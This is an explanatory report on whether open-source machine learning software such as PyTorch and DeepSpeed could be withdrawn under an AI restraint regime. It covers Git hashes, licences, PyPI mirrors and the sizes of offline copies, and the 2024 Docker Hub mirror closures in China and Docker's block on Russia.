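# Mirrors, forks and archives of open-source machine learning software, and whether it could be withdrawn

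## What AI software consists of and what withdrawing it could mean

Developers train and run AI models with a stack of programs that make up the software layer of AI. Most of these programs are open source, meaning their publishers put the human-readable code on the internet and let anyone copy, change and share it. Developers also need chips, data, skilled people and, to run a finished model, its weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Chips come from a few factories, and customs officers can stop them at a border, but software costs almost nothing to copy, and many people and companies already have copies.

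Whether open-source machine learning software could be withdrawn matters for any restraint regime, meaning a law, export rule or treaty intended to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. Governments that agreed on one might try to withdraw the software too, or they might have to assume that it will stay in circulation. Which is realistic depends on what the software is, how copies of it work, and what "withdraw" would mean.

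### One training job, from top to bottom

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on several thousand Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Its engineers begin with a training script, a fairly short program, usually written in Python, that sets the size of the model, the data to read and how often to save progress. Companies write their own or adapt a public one. Nvidia's *Megatron-LM and Megatron Core* is a repository (a project's source code and its recorded history of changes) that contains both ready-made scripts and the library they depend on.

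That library, Megatron Core, is software that spreads the training of one model over many chips. The simplest way to do this, data parallelism, puts a full copy of the model on every chip and feeds each a different slice of the data. This fails when the model is too big for one chip's memory. Tensor parallelism therefore splits the model's large tables of numbers across chips, and pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips. Big runs combine these methods, and it is hard to do so without leaving chips idle. Nvidia trained test models of up to 462 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on as many as 6,144 chips, and reports that 41 to 48 percent of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed went into the model's own calculations. When it spread one model of 175 billion parameters over 4,608 chips instead of 96, the share fell only from 47 to 42 percent. The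 methods are public, so a developer who lost the library could write another, but would lose the tuning behind those percentages.

Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists release 0.5.0 of Megatron-LM under an "OpenBSD" licence, one of a family of very permissive licences. The other well-known training library, DeepSpeed, began at Microsoft, which gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, in January 2025, according to PyTorch. DeepSpeed is licensed under Apache 2.0. By May 2026, Ecosyste.ms counted 4,831 forks of DeepSpeed, which are copies of its repository that people can develop separately from the original.

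Below the training library sits the framework, a general library for computing with arrays of numbers and their gradients. In this job it is PyTorch, which grew up at Facebook (now Meta) and which the PyTorch Foundation now looks after; Google's JAX does similar work. A gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes when one of its weights changes. If a weight *w* affects an intermediate result *y*, and *y* affects the error *L*, then

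dL/dw = dL/dy × dy/dw.

A model is a very long series of such steps. PyTorch records each operation as the model runs forwards, on what its developers call a tape, then replays the tape backwards, multiplying the rates of change. The training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. Before frameworks existed, programmers worked all this out by hand for each new model.

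PyTorch relies on specialised libraries for heavy arithmetic. Its introduction lists Intel's MKL, for ordinary processors, and Nvidia's cuDNN, for neural-network operations on Nvidia GPUs. Both companies ship these as compiled code without the source. The introduction also lists Nvidia's NCCL, which moves data between chips. If a thousand chips have each computed gradients from their own slice of data, each chip needs the sum of all thousand before the next step, and NCCL carries out that exchange. One stalled GPU can halt an entire run, according to the announcement of version 2.15 (PyTorch, 2026). Nvidia released NCCL under a BSD licence, according to an early Nvidia README, so anyone may read its code. *Demystifying NCCL*, a 2025 analysis of its protocols, nevertheless describes the library's internal design as "largely opaque" despite the open code.

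The bottom layer consists of the driver, which the operating system uses to send work to the chip, and CUDA, the toolkit that turns programs into instructions for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia publishes both, largely as compiled code on its own terms, and they are the part of the stack that outsiders can't freely rebuild. *DFSG NEW Queue* (2026), where the volunteers who run the operating system Debian check the licences of incoming software, lists two builds of PyTorch. The build for ordinary processors goes into Debian's main collection and covers five processor families. The CUDA build goes into a side section because it depends on Nvidia's "non-free" toolkit.

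A few organisations publish the official versions of nearly all the software in this job. The PyTorch Foundation hosts PyTorch and DeepSpeed, along with vLLM, a widely used program for running finished models (Simpson, 2026, *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*). Nvidia publishes most of the rest. Anyone who wanted to close the official sources would therefore need to approach only a few organisations.

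### Copies and how to check them

A project's upstream is the official source from which others take copies. Nearly all these projects keep their code in Git, a program that records changes as commits, and many host the repository on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The PyTorch 2.15 release included 3,117 commits from 583 contributors.

To work on the code, a programmer makes a clone. In older systems this meant fetching the current files from a central server, which kept the history to itself. Git's clone command downloads the whole repository, every past version included, unless the user asks for less. Git's *Distributed* draws the consequence: every user in effect has a full backup of the main server, and any one of these copies could replace it. The size of the crowd is easy to underestimate. One fork of PyTorch on GitHub, so obscure that no user of the site has bookmarked it, holds 103,178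 commits of the project's history. (A fork like that sits on the same company's servers as the original. A clone on somebody's laptop does not.)

One exception is the shallow clone, which a user can request to get only the latest version. It can be much faster: Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, cites a project of about 2,500 commits that takes about five minutes to clone in full and about three seconds to clone shallowly. Machines that fetch code just to build it have little use for the history, so download counts overstate the number of full backups. The other exception is borrowed code. PyTorch relies on dozens of outside projects, and Debian's packagers list forty folders of such code that they remove and replace with other copies. Much of it is in separate repositories that a programmer has to fetch with a further command, so someone who runs only the first command gets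 PyTorch's history but cannot build PyTorch.

How would anyone know that a copy from a stranger's disk is genuine? Git answers with hashes. A hash function turns any string of bytes, however long, into a short number of fixed length, and the same bytes always give the same number. Git has always used a function named SHA-1, whose output is 160 bits, or 40 characters when written out. Each file gets a hash. A commit contains the hash of the full list of files and also the hash of the commit before it, and then Git hashes the commit itself:

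hash of commit *n* = SHA-1(list of files *n*, hash of commit *n* − 1, author, date, message).

Changing one letter in a file from 2017 changes its hash, and so changes the hash of the commit containing it and of every commit built on that one. Chacon (2026) writes in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that hashing the latest commit in effect hashes everything before it, possibly millions of files. Anyone who knows the 40-character commit hash of a PyTorch release can therefore clone the code from any source, let Git recompute the hashes, and compare. This check also covers the borrowed repositories, because the main project records the exact commit it needs from each.

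The check shows only that the copy matches the hash, so the hash itself has to come from a trustworthy source, and a faithful copy of bad code passes. Researchers have also produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, which Chacon estimates would cost a few tens of thousands of dollars today. To exploit this, an attacker has to prepare both files in advance, get the harmless one into the project and swap it later. Forging a substitute for a file that an honest programmer has already written is much harder, and no published attack on SHA-1 comes close to doing it. Git's developers nonetheless expect SHA-1 to be broken completely in time, according to *Upcoming breaking changes*. They plan to make the stronger SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, which had not been released by early December 2026. Existing repositories can stay as they are. Chacon thinks the switch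 will cost far more than it is worth. The dispute hardly matters to someone storing PyTorch against a future ban, because they can compute a SHA-256 hash of the whole archive today, in minutes, and write it down.

Most users never work with a repository. They install a package, a ready-to-install file of software that is often already compiled for one kind of machine. Packages come from a public index such as the Python Package Index or from one of its mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of another server's files. Installing a package is quicker and takes less skill than compiling PyTorch from source, which needs at least 10 gigabytes of disk space and 30 to 60 minutes for the first build. But a package does not include the code's history, and it works only on certain hardware. PyTorch 2.15, for example, has separate packages for two versions of Nvidia's CUDA and for ROCm, AMD's equivalent.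 A container image combines the program with Python, the supporting libraries and most of an operating system, so that it runs the same way on different machines. PyTorch's developers publish one on Docker Hub, a public store of such images. The image does not include the chip driver, which has to be on the machine itself.

### What the licences allow

Copyright law forbids copying by default, so all this copying depends on licences. The three-clause BSD licence, PyTorch's main one, lets anyone use and redistribute the code, changed or unchanged, as source or as compiled files. Users must keep the copyright notice and may not use the developers' names to endorse a product. The MIT licence, which Debian's reviewers call "Expat", is about as permissive, letting users copy, modify, sell and sublicense the software as long as they keep the notice. PyTorch includes a script under this licence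 that translates CUDA code for AMD's chips.

In SPDX's copy of the *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license". Microsoft therefore could not cancel the copyright permission it gave for DeepSpeed under this licence. Contributors also grant a patent licence, which a user loses by suing anyone over patents in the software, but such a lawsuit does not end the copyright licence.

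The BSD and MIT licenses have no end date and no clause that lets the owner cancel, but they also lack the word "irrevocable", so a lawyer could at least argue that they can be revoked. Even if that argument succeeded, each of PyTorch's copyright holders could at most revoke permission for its own part of the code. Debian's list of holders for the main code includes Facebook, Google, DeepMind, New York University and a Swiss research institute.

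An owner can still stop publishing, put the next version under stricter terms or keep it private. It can also refuse the use of its trademarks, which the Apache licence does not cover, so a fork may need a new name. None of this changes the terms of earlier releases. Anyone who has the Megatron-LM code from release 0.5.0 holds it under that release's terms, whatever Nvidia decides about later ones. A licence settles only what the copyright owner may object to, so a government could outlaw the software regardless.

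### Five meanings of "withdrawn"

A program can be withdrawn in one sense and still be usable, and people arguing about whether AI software could be "taken back" often confuse the different senses of withdrawal.

Withdrawal could mean that the publisher removes the software. The PyTorch Foundation, for example, could delete its repositories and packages in an afternoon. The official address would stop working, and automated builds that pointed to it would fail. Existing clones, forks and mirrors would be unaffected.

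The software would be *gone from public servers* only if the hosting sites, the mirrors and the archives (stores meant to keep every version they have received) all removed their copies in every country where they operate. Copies would remain on offline machines and disks, but newcomers would have to know somebody who had one. Hashes would make sharing these copies safer, because the recipient could check the files without trusting the person who brought them.

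Withdrawal could mean making the software illegal to hold or use, even if copies remain widely available. The threat of punishment would deter a company with a data centre, staff and shareholders far more than a student with a laptop. A law could also ban distribution but not possession, or ban only some uses, such as training above a certain size.

A complete and lawful copy of the software is of little use if it cannot run on the available chips. PyTorch only recently added initial support for Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of chips, so a copy saved before then lacks it. This kind of withdrawal can happen unintentionally as old chips wear out. It is also the kind that a chip maker is best placed to impose.

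Withdrawal could mean that the software is no longer maintained. Unchanged software fails gradually as the systems around it change, a process known as software decay. For example, Nvidia dropped Python 3.10 from Megatron Core as of version 0.17.0 and told developers who build on it to move to 3.12 or later. As every library in the stack makes changes like this, an abandoned copy soon stops working with current versions of the others. A user can delay this for years by keeping the same versions of Python, the libraries and the driver on the same chips, for as long as the chips last.

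## The Python Package Index and its mirrors

Most people who install PyTorch, JAX or DeepSpeed get them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository that the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs. In March 2026 PyPI offered 736,344 packages in about 8.2 million versions, according to piwheels' *PyPI stats 2026* (2026), up from 311,063 packages in 2021. A government that wanted to keep AI software from newcomers would probably start with PyPI. Its success would depend on who else holds copies and what happens to those copies when PyPI deletes the originals.

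### From request to installation

When a user types "pip install torch", pip, Python's standard installer, requests the page for the project "torch" from PyPI. The page lists the files the project has published, in a format defined by the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*. Each entry gives the file's name and address and should include a hash, preferably SHA-256. An index can provide the list in HTML or JSON, and the JSON version must also give each file's size in bytes.

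Pip picks from this list the newest file that suits the user's Python version, operating system and processor. It downloads the file, computes its hash and rejects the file if the hash differs from the listed one. Then it reads the package's list of dependencies (the other packages it needs) and repeats the process for each.

None of this requires PyPI in particular. The standard lets an index keep its files anywhere. According to PyPI's *Introduction*, PyPI works out each file's address from its checksum (hash) and never changes that address. A mirror can store the same file at the same path, and a user can switch to the mirror by changing one address in pip's settings. PyPI advises organisations that download a lot to run their own mirror or cache. PyPI stopped developing the HTML version of its lists in August 2026 but still adds new packages to it, according to PyPI's *The HTML representation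 of the index API is now frozen* (2026), so older installers and mirrors keep working.

### How bandersnatch copies the index

The usual tool for copying PyPI is bandersnatch, a free program that volunteers maintain. The pepy.tech page *bandersnatch* lists version 8.3.0 from 2 December 2026 and about 15,900 downloads in the previous 30 days, some of them by automated tests.

Bandersnatch relies on a journal in which PyPI records every change, such as a new file or a deletion, under a rising serial number. PyPI gives an example from its test server, where entry 4601226 records the addition of one file to the project openllm. On each run, bandersnatch does the following:

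1. It downloads PyPI's list of all projects, which gives the serial number of the latest change to each, and picks out the projects that have changed since its last run.
2. For each of those projects, it asks PyPI for the list of files, with their checksums and paths.
3. It downloads the files it lacks, a few at a time. Its developers recommend one to three parallel downloads for ordinary users and allow no more than ten.
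4. It checks files against PyPI's checksums and stores them in folders whose names come from those checksums.
5. It writes a page for each project, in HTML and in JSON, that lists the files and links to the local copies.

Running bandersnatch produces a folder of ordinary files that any web server can serve without a database or any of PyPI's own code. bandersnatch's sample schedule repeats the run every two minutes. The copy includes only what installers need, so features such as PyPI's search do not work on it.

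For users who want packages on a network with no internet connection, bandersnatch writes a list of the files that each run added or changed. Its *Mirror Configuration* suggests copying those files to an external drive or sending them through a diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. Since version 7.0.0, released in November 2025, bandersnatch can also copy from another mirror instead of PyPI, according to its *Releases*. People could therefore create new mirrors from a surviving one if PyPI closed.

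As with Git, the hash has to come from a trustworthy source. A mirror supplies the hashes along with the links, so someone who controls it can alter a file and its hash together. Many software projects keep an independent record in a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of everything they install.

### Growth, and how much of it comes from AI

In 2015, a Python developer who asked about PyPI's size was told it was roughly 215 GB (Coghlan, 2015, *Current PyPI storage requirements?*). Jeremy Stanley, who helped to run a full mirror, measured it at 488 GiB (524 GB) in February 2017 (Stanley, 2017, *Indexing modules in Python distributions*). By 2026 the usual figure was 41.8 TB, given in velodex's *From bandersnatch*, a guide by the maker of a rival tool. PyPI's own statistics give a slightly higher total of 43.6 TB in August 2026, up from 21.0 TB in May 2024.

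PyPI grew about 83-fold in nine and a half years, doubling roughly every 18 months on average. The most recent doubling took a little over two years, but between May 2024 and August 2026 PyPI gained about 840 GB a month, more than its entire size in early 2017.

Eight of the first ten projects on PyPI's list of its 100 largest are machine learning software. The biggest family is TensorFlow, an older Google framework, whose 13 entries come to about 2.9 TB. About 2 TB of that is nightly builds, which are versions compiled every night for people who want to test the latest code. PyTorch is fifth on the list with 271 GB. These projects take up so much space because each release includes a separate compiled file for each combination of Python version, operating system and processor.

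The 100 largest projects together hold only about 8.2 TB, less than a fifth of PyPI. The remaining 35 TB is spread over more than 700,000 smaller projects. The frameworks alone have not accounted for PyPI's size for about eight years. Many of the smaller projects also relate to AI. For example, piwheels found 13,420 package names containing "mcp", the abbreviation of a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools.

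The human-written code on PyPI takes up far less space than the compiled files. In 2023 a developer announced in *You can now download PyPI locally* that he had put nearly all the code on PyPI into a series of Git repositories, a download of less than 370 GB. That is under 2 percent of what PyPI held the following spring. The copy is this small because Git stores identical files only once and the developer left out binary files and very large data files. Most of PyTorch's working parts are compiled, so the copy would be useful for reading the code on PyPI but not for installing a framework like PyTorch. One early user, on Windows, got a corrupt download and had to start again with a single repository.

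### OpenDev's change from a mirror to a cache

Stanley's mirror served OpenDev, which runs development servers for OpenStack, a free system for building cloud services. OpenDev's test machines run in several cloud providers' regions and repeatedly install Python packages. A nearby copy saved them from fetching everything over the internet.

By September 2018 OpenDev had given up the full mirror. In a 2026 forum discussion of *PEP 833*, the proposal to freeze PyPI's HTML lists, an OpenDev engineer recalled that the cost of storage "became overwhelming when AI-oriented projects started uploading massive nightly dataset builds". The engineer remembered the mirror growing at least tenfold in a few months, which may overstate the speed, since PyPI had reached a little over 2 TB by 2018, about four times Stanley's figure from the year before. The cause is clearer, as TensorFlow's nightly builds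 seemed at the time to make up most of the data on PyPI.

OpenDev replaced the mirror with a cache, a server that stores only the files its users have requested. An ordinary Apache web server in each region passes requests on to PyPI and stores the responses for later requests. velodex, which promotes this approach to its own users, says that most mirrors exist to serve a set of packages thousands of times smaller than PyPI. OpenDev's experience and PyPI's traffic are consistent with this. PyPI transferred 1.92 exabytes in 2025 (PyPI, 2025), about 44,000 times the size of its entire store in August 2026. Most of that traffic must be repeated downloads of the same popular files.

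If PyPI closed, a company with a cache could probably go on installing the versions it already used, as long as the cache was set to keep old files. It could not get a version that nobody there had requested, and it would learn which versions were missing only when an installation failed.

### Deleted and yanked releases

A developer who finds a fault in a release can "yank" it. Yanking leaves the file in place but marks it, often with a reason, and installers ignore it except in special cases, mainly when a user asks for that exact version. If the developer deletes the file instead, PyPI removes it from the project's page at once, and pip can no longer find it.

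When a developer deletes a PyTorch release, PyPI stops listing it but usually keeps a private copy that it could restore. In the forum thread *An index for deleted PyPI packages / versions*, a member of PyPI's team wrote that PyPI never removes files from its own storage unless the law obliges it to, which is "very rare". A restraint regime could legally oblige PyPI to destroy these private copies as well.

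Most removals of whole projects are a defence against malicious packages. Attackers upload packages with names one typing error away from popular ones, or steal a developer's password and publish a poisoned version. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 with one full-time safety employee and a handful of volunteers, and closed 66 percent of them within four hours. One participant in the forum thread wrote that projects that have vanished completely were probably malicious and have no value to anyone, while single missing versions usually come from honest projects that wanted to stay under PyPI's size limit or were too eager to remove faulty code.

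Google has several times deleted versions of jaxlib, the compiled part of JAX, from PyPI, breaking the software of people who depended on them. One of those people helped fund StableBuild, a start-up that takes a daily snapshot of PyPI and publishes every file deleted since September 2023, including jaxlib 0.4.4. Because most deleted projects are malware, StableBuild's archive also contains a lot of malware, and it now shows warnings next to packages on a public list of malicious ones. Posit, a company that makes data-science tools, also keeps dated snapshots, and Posit's *PyPI Mirror* describes them as a way for customers to install packages as PyPI stood on an earlier day.

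*PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) proposed that PyPI stop most deletions. Developers could have deleted a file only within 72 hours of uploading it, and after that could only have yanked it. They could still have deleted test releases at any time, and PyPI's administrators could still have removed anything. The change would have made PyPI much more like an archive, but Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 after a discussion about whether a PEP was the right way to change PyPI's rules.

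Since July 2026, PyPI has accepted no new files for a release once it is 14 days old, so that an attacker with stolen credentials can't add a malicious file to a version that people have trusted for years. Debate over this restriction restarted after attackers compromised two packages in March, including LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models (PyPI, *Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The rule also makes archiving easier, because an archivist who waits two weeks can copy a release in its final form. PyPI warns users not to rely on the rule yet, because tools have no agreed way to check whether a release is closed.

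### What a mirror does when PyPI deletes something

OpenDev's old configuration file for bandersnatch, which it still publishes, set the program to delete whatever PyPI deleted. According to a comment in the file, operators of official mirrors needed to keep this setting on. If PyPI deleted PyTorch, a mirror with this setting would soon delete it too.

Current versions of bandersnatch do not automatically delete packages that PyPI has removed, which annoys some operators. In the bug report *Packages are not automatically deleted + delete CLI bugs*, the maintainer Cooper Lees explained that when PyPI deletes a version, bandersnatch rewrites the project's page without it, so pip can no longer find it. The file stays on the mirror's disk, "wasting disk space" in his words, until the operator runs a separate clean-up command. Operators report that when PyPI deletes a whole project, their copy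 remains. One of them described such a case in *Enhance bandersnatch mirror to optionally delete packages detected as no longer found*. On 6 March, the mirror copied a package containing a backdoor. By the next day bandersnatch had detected that PyPI had removed it, but the package stayed on the mirror until 18 March, when staff came across it and deleted it by hand.

If PyPI deleted every version of PyTorch, a bandersnatch mirror would most likely still have the files, though its users might have trouble finding them. Keeping deleted files is a fault when they contain malware, but it is a partial safeguard against withdrawal. An operator who acted in time could stop the scheduled runs and freeze the mirror as it was. Bandersnatch can also keep earlier versions of its index pages, in case a change at PyPI leaves them blank, but this option is off by default.

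To serve as an archive, a mirror has to keep the old index as well as the old files, and its operator has to avoid running the clean-up command when disks fill up. The operator may also have to defend the archive against complaints. PyPI's terms have uploaders of openly licensed packages promise that "any mirroring facility, public or private" may redistribute them. A participant in the thread about deleted packages pointed out that the terms don't define "mirroring facility", and that a court might not apply it to someone who hands out files PyPI has removed. This hardly matters for PyTorch, because its own licence lets anyone redistribute it, but it matters more for chip makers' packages under stricter terms.

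### The public mirrors

The largest cluster of public mirrors is in China. The blog post *Cloudflare's New PyPI Mirror Service* says that people in mainland China cannot reach PyPI directly and names mirrors at Tsinghua University, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Huawei Cloud. That is probably too strong, since Tsinghua's instructions mention only users with a poor connection to PyPI, but either problem is a good reason to use a domestic mirror.

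Tsinghua's mirror, run by the university's TUNA association, starts a new synchronisation five minutes after the last successful one, according to TUNA's *PyPI 软件仓库* ("PyPI software repository"). The mirror at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) depends on Tsinghua's. USTC's *PyPI* says that it copies its index from TUNA, caches package files according to demand, and redirects users to TUNA for anything it lacks. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Linux user group, like OpenDev, found that PyPI took too much space, so in October 2019 it stopped storing the packages and began passing requests on to PyPI. The group returned to a full synchronisation in December 2020 with what SJTUG's *pypi-packages* calls a smart cache.

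Five public addresses may therefore provide only two or three complete copies. If TUNA went offline, USTC's users would almost immediately lose access to packages that were not already cached. However, an American order to PyPI would not bind Tsinghua or Alibaba, and their copies would stay online unless their operators or the Chinese government decided to take them down, as happened to Docker Hub mirrors in 2024. Each operator's software and settings would determine whether its mirror kept serving packages that PyPI had deleted.

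A complete copy of PyPI does not include every build of PyTorch. A package's file name can specify the Python version, operating system and processor but not the CUDA version, so PyTorch's developers publish their nightly builds and builds for CUDA versions not covered on PyPI on their own download server. Bandersnatch does not collect these builds when it copies PyPI, so anyone who needs them has to mirror PyTorch's server too. *Tiny Torch Mirror*, a small program by luocfprime, copies packages from that server and serves them on machines without network access.

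### How long a full copy takes

Suppose someone wants all of PyPI and has a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is common in offices and available in many homes. For 41.8 TB, at 8 bits to the byte:

41.8 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 334,400 seconds, or about 3.9 days.

At PyPI's own figure of 43.6 TB the answer is 4.0 days. The files would fit on two 24 TB hard disks.

These are minimum times. Stanley told people to expect several days for 488 GiB, which a gigabit line could in theory carry in 70 minutes. Bandersnatch requests millions of files individually, with only a few downloads running at once, and most of the time taken by a small file is spent waiting for the server to respond. The average file is probably larger now, which helps, but a first copy could easily take weeks. Keeping the copy up to date takes much less bandwidth, because PyPI's growth since May 2024 works out at about 2.5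 megabits per second, which a slow home connection could manage. Anyone who wants a full copy before a ban has to start early, but maintaining it after that takes little more than disk space.

### A complete offline set

An AI developer has no use for most of PyPI. The packages needed for training are PyTorch with its Nvidia libraries, JAX, Megatron Core, DeepSpeed, and the general-purpose packages these depend on. PyPI's list of its 100 largest projects is enough to set an upper limit on the total size of these packages, because it gives the combined size of each project's files across all releases and platforms. The smallest project on the list has 28.1 GB of files, so any unlisted project has less. Forty is a generous allowance for the number of unlisted packages needed, including the training libraries and Nvidia's smaller libraries.

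| Package | All releases, all platforms |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | 271.4 GB |
| Nvidia cuDNN for CUDA 12 | 87.6 GB |
| SciPy (which JAX needs) | 82.8 GB |
| jaxlib | 57.7 GB |
| NumPy | 54.1 GB |
| About 40 others, each under 28.1 GB | under 1,124 GB |
| Total | under 1,678 GB |

Every version of the 40 packages that PyPI carries, for every kind of computer, fits on one 2 TB disk and would take less than four hours to download at a gigabit per second. The actual total must be far smaller, because most of the 40 are small. Posit advises customers who use deep learning packages to plan for 500 GB or more.

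A developer with one kind of machine needs much less still. PyPI holds dozens of PyTorch releases, most with separate files for several Python versions and operating systems, so the current release for one platform is a small part of the total. If that part were as much as 2 percent of the ceiling, the set would come to about 34 GB, which fits on a cheap USB stick, but it is probably under 10 GB. The exact total for a particular machine is easy to calculate because the JSON index gives the size of every file, and bandersnatch can download only the files needed by filtering by package name, platform and Python version.

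Installing the packages from the stick on a machine with no network also requires Python, an operating system and Nvidia's driver, which have to come from elsewhere. It requires a compiler too if any package in the set comes only as source code.

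## The closing of Docker Hub mirrors in China in 2024

The packages on that USB stick don't include Python or an operating system, but a container image supplies both. Such images usually come from Docker Hub, which the American company Docker runs. In June 2024 several Chinese universities and cloud companies closed or restricted their Docker Hub mirrors, mostly without giving a reason.

### What Docker Hub supplies

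Docker Hub is a registry, a server that stores container images and sends them out on request. When a developer asks for an image, Docker's program fetches a short list of the layers that make it up. Each layer is a bundle of files with its own SHA-256 hash. The program downloads the layers that the machine lacks, checks them against their hashes and stacks them into one file system. Developers usually build their images on somebody else's. For training, that base image may contain only a small Linux system or may already include PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries.

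AI developers like these images because it is hard to find versions of Python, PyTorch and Nvidia's libraries that work together, and an image fixes a combination that somebody has already tested. Docker has built on this demand. According to its release notes, it opened Docker Hub's AI Catalog to users of its desktop program in December 2024.

One missing image can stop an installation. In *DGX Spark (GB10) Ubuntu 24.04 下 NemoClaw 部署*, a 2026 post on Nvidia's developer forum, a user asks for help setting up Nvidia's NemoClaw software on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work. The set-up needed a standard image containing a JavaScript engine, but the request to Docker Hub timed out. Nvidia's own images downloaded normally.

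Mirrors in China gave users a faster route to Docker Hub. USTC opened one in May 2015 for people on and off campus. It allowed downloads only, and users still needed access to one of Docker's own servers, according to USTC Mirrors (2015). At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, SJTUG's *docker-registry* describes a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests on to Docker Hub and relays the answers. Unlike Tsinghua's PyPI mirror, it never held a full copy of what it served.

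### What closed, and when

*How to Bypass Dockerhub Mirror Outages with Alternative Registries*, a post on the blog Full-Stack DevOps & Kubernetes, reports that several university mirrors announced they would stop serving Docker Hub images from 6 June 2024. It lists the Shanghai Jiao Tong and USTC addresses as unavailable. In the writer's tests, the mirrors run by Nanjing University, Tencent Cloud and the internet company NetEase had also failed, as had a Chinese registry under Docker's own name. Alibaba Cloud's mirror still worked.

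Easton's developer blog post *Best Docker Registry Mirror China 2026* adds Baidu to the list and dates nearly all the failures to 6 June, but the dates varied more than that. Alibaba Cloud's *Announcement on the adjustment of the image accelerator feature of Container Registry* (2024) gives 2 July as the date of its change. From then on, only customers working on Alibaba's own cloud could use the mirror, and only for a limited range of images. USTC had restricted its service much earlier. A USTC Mirrors maintenance notice from March 2022 already describes the container registry as one for users on campus, so people elsewhere had probably lost access at least two years before the other closures.

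Tests from a single machine also can't distinguish a closed mirror from one that now serves only its owner's customers. For Tencent, NetEase and Baidu, the evidence supports little more than the claim that the public lost access.

### Was there an official order?

The clearest evidence comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong's Linux user group. In a notice whose heading attributed the removal to regulatory requirements, the group told users that it had received notice from above and was suspending the mirror immediately. It added that Docker's tools would normally return to the official source automatically. It did not name the authority, the rule or the reason. The Chinese word for "above" (*shangji*) covers anyone higher in the hierarchy, so the instruction could have come from the university's administration, either passing on an order or acting on its own reading of the rules.

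Alibaba Cloud mentioned no order and said its aim was to "further standardize the use of image accelerators". It also warned customers to think carefully before depending on Docker Hub images for live services.

Other writers have gone further than the operators did. Sabio and Liu, in *Does Docker Hub Work in China?* (2026), write that the main domestic registries "were required to shut down", but they cite no order. Their employer, AppInChina, sells a replacement service. Easton attributes the closures to a mix of compliance and cost, also without a source. Python Programming Learning Circle, in *Docker Image Registry Access Restored in China*, calls the exact cause unclear. (The restored access in that title concerned two sites that distribute Docker's program, which is a separate matter from images.)

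The universities were probably instructed to close their mirrors. Cost alone is unlikely to have led separate institutions to stop on the same day, and one of them cited its superiors. The evidence that companies were also instructed is weaker, because a free public mirror is expensive to run and Alibaba kept its service for paying customers. No order has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether one covered all mirrors or how long it was meant to last.

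American export rules are a less convincing explanation. Sabio and Liu point out that since August 2020 Docker's terms have barred organisations on the US Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that American firms may not freely supply. But Docker's staff have said that the company does not intend to block China, and have attributed the failures to network faults, including wrong entries in the system that translates site names into addresses. Whatever the cause, direct access was already poor when the mirrors closed. Sabio and Liu report that Docker's website had been unreachable from China since May 2023, and that there was also some trouble downloading images.

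### The next two years

Developers who went back to downloading directly from Docker Hub found it slow. Easton reports that an image of a few hundred megabytes takes at least half an hour, when the download finishes at all. If that means 300 MB in 30 minutes, a 5 GB AI image would take more than eight hours. In July 2026 Sabio and Liu still described direct access as slow and often impossible.

Docker also limits free downloads. In a post updated in April 2025, Docker (2025) put the limit at 100 images every six hours for people without an account and 200 for those with a free one. It had planned tighter limits from 1 April 2025 but did not enforce them, contrary to what Easton says.

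Some mirrors kept running, including one from DaoCloud, a Chinese cloud software company, that covers Docker Hub, Nvidia's registry and several others. Slides from 2024 by Zhang of DaoCloud describe a third round of improvements that year, and Easton found the mirror fairly stable in December 2025. That a known Chinese company could keep it open suggests there was no uniform ban on mirroring Docker Hub. Volunteers opened other mirrors, though Easton warns that some carry only common images and that any of them might run out of money. A market has also developed. For example, 轩辕镜像, which calls itself Xuanyuan Mirror in English, has a button for buying download traffic on its page *openspeedtest/latest Docker 镜像*.

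Since 14 October 2026, the mirror at Huazhong University of Science and Technology has offered selected container images, according to the news page that carries Paul Liu's *Mirror Site Disk Recovery* (2026). Its operator decides in advance which images to distribute, whereas Shanghai Jiao Tong's proxy passed on whatever users asked for.

Mirrors of Python packages seem to have continued as before. In November 2024, five months after Shanghai Jiao Tong closed its Docker proxy, SJTUG's *anaconda* still gave instructions for downloading Python packages, including PyTorch, from the same university. In September 2026 Westlake University's *Official Software Mirror Service* listed both PyPI and Anaconda. None of the operators has explained the difference. One guess is that container images worry regulators because they can hold an entire operating system and any other software, but people can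 upload almost anything to PyPI as well. Chinese developers lost the ready-made images but could still get PyTorch, so the closures slowed them down without cutting them off from AI software.

### Docker's block on Russia

On 30 May 2024, a week before the Chinese closures, Docker itself cut off Russia. Users there who requested an image got an error message, which one of them posted in *Docker.hub is not accessible from Russia* on Docker's forum. The message said that Docker, as an American company, had to comply with export controls and was blocking addresses in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea, Sudan and Syria. The list did not include Russia, but people reported the same error from St Petersburg, from Barnaul in Siberia and from servers at Yandex, a Russian cloud provider.

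After the invasion of Ukraine, Docker announced that it would do no business with Russian or Belarusian companies and would take no payments from either country. Docker (2022) called this its response for "this period". Free downloads continued for two more years. The Record's *Developer platform Docker Hub suspends services in Russia* (2024) reports that Docker gave no warning and did not answer a request for comment. A lawyer interviewed by the newspaper Kommersant suspected a link to a rule on cloud services that the US Commerce Department had proposed in January, but The Record could not confirm this. The message may have reached Russians by mistake, or Docker may have extended the block without changing the wording.

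Some Russian companies complained that they could no longer retrieve their own projects after Docker Hub blocked their access. They had been using it to store their work as well as to publish it.

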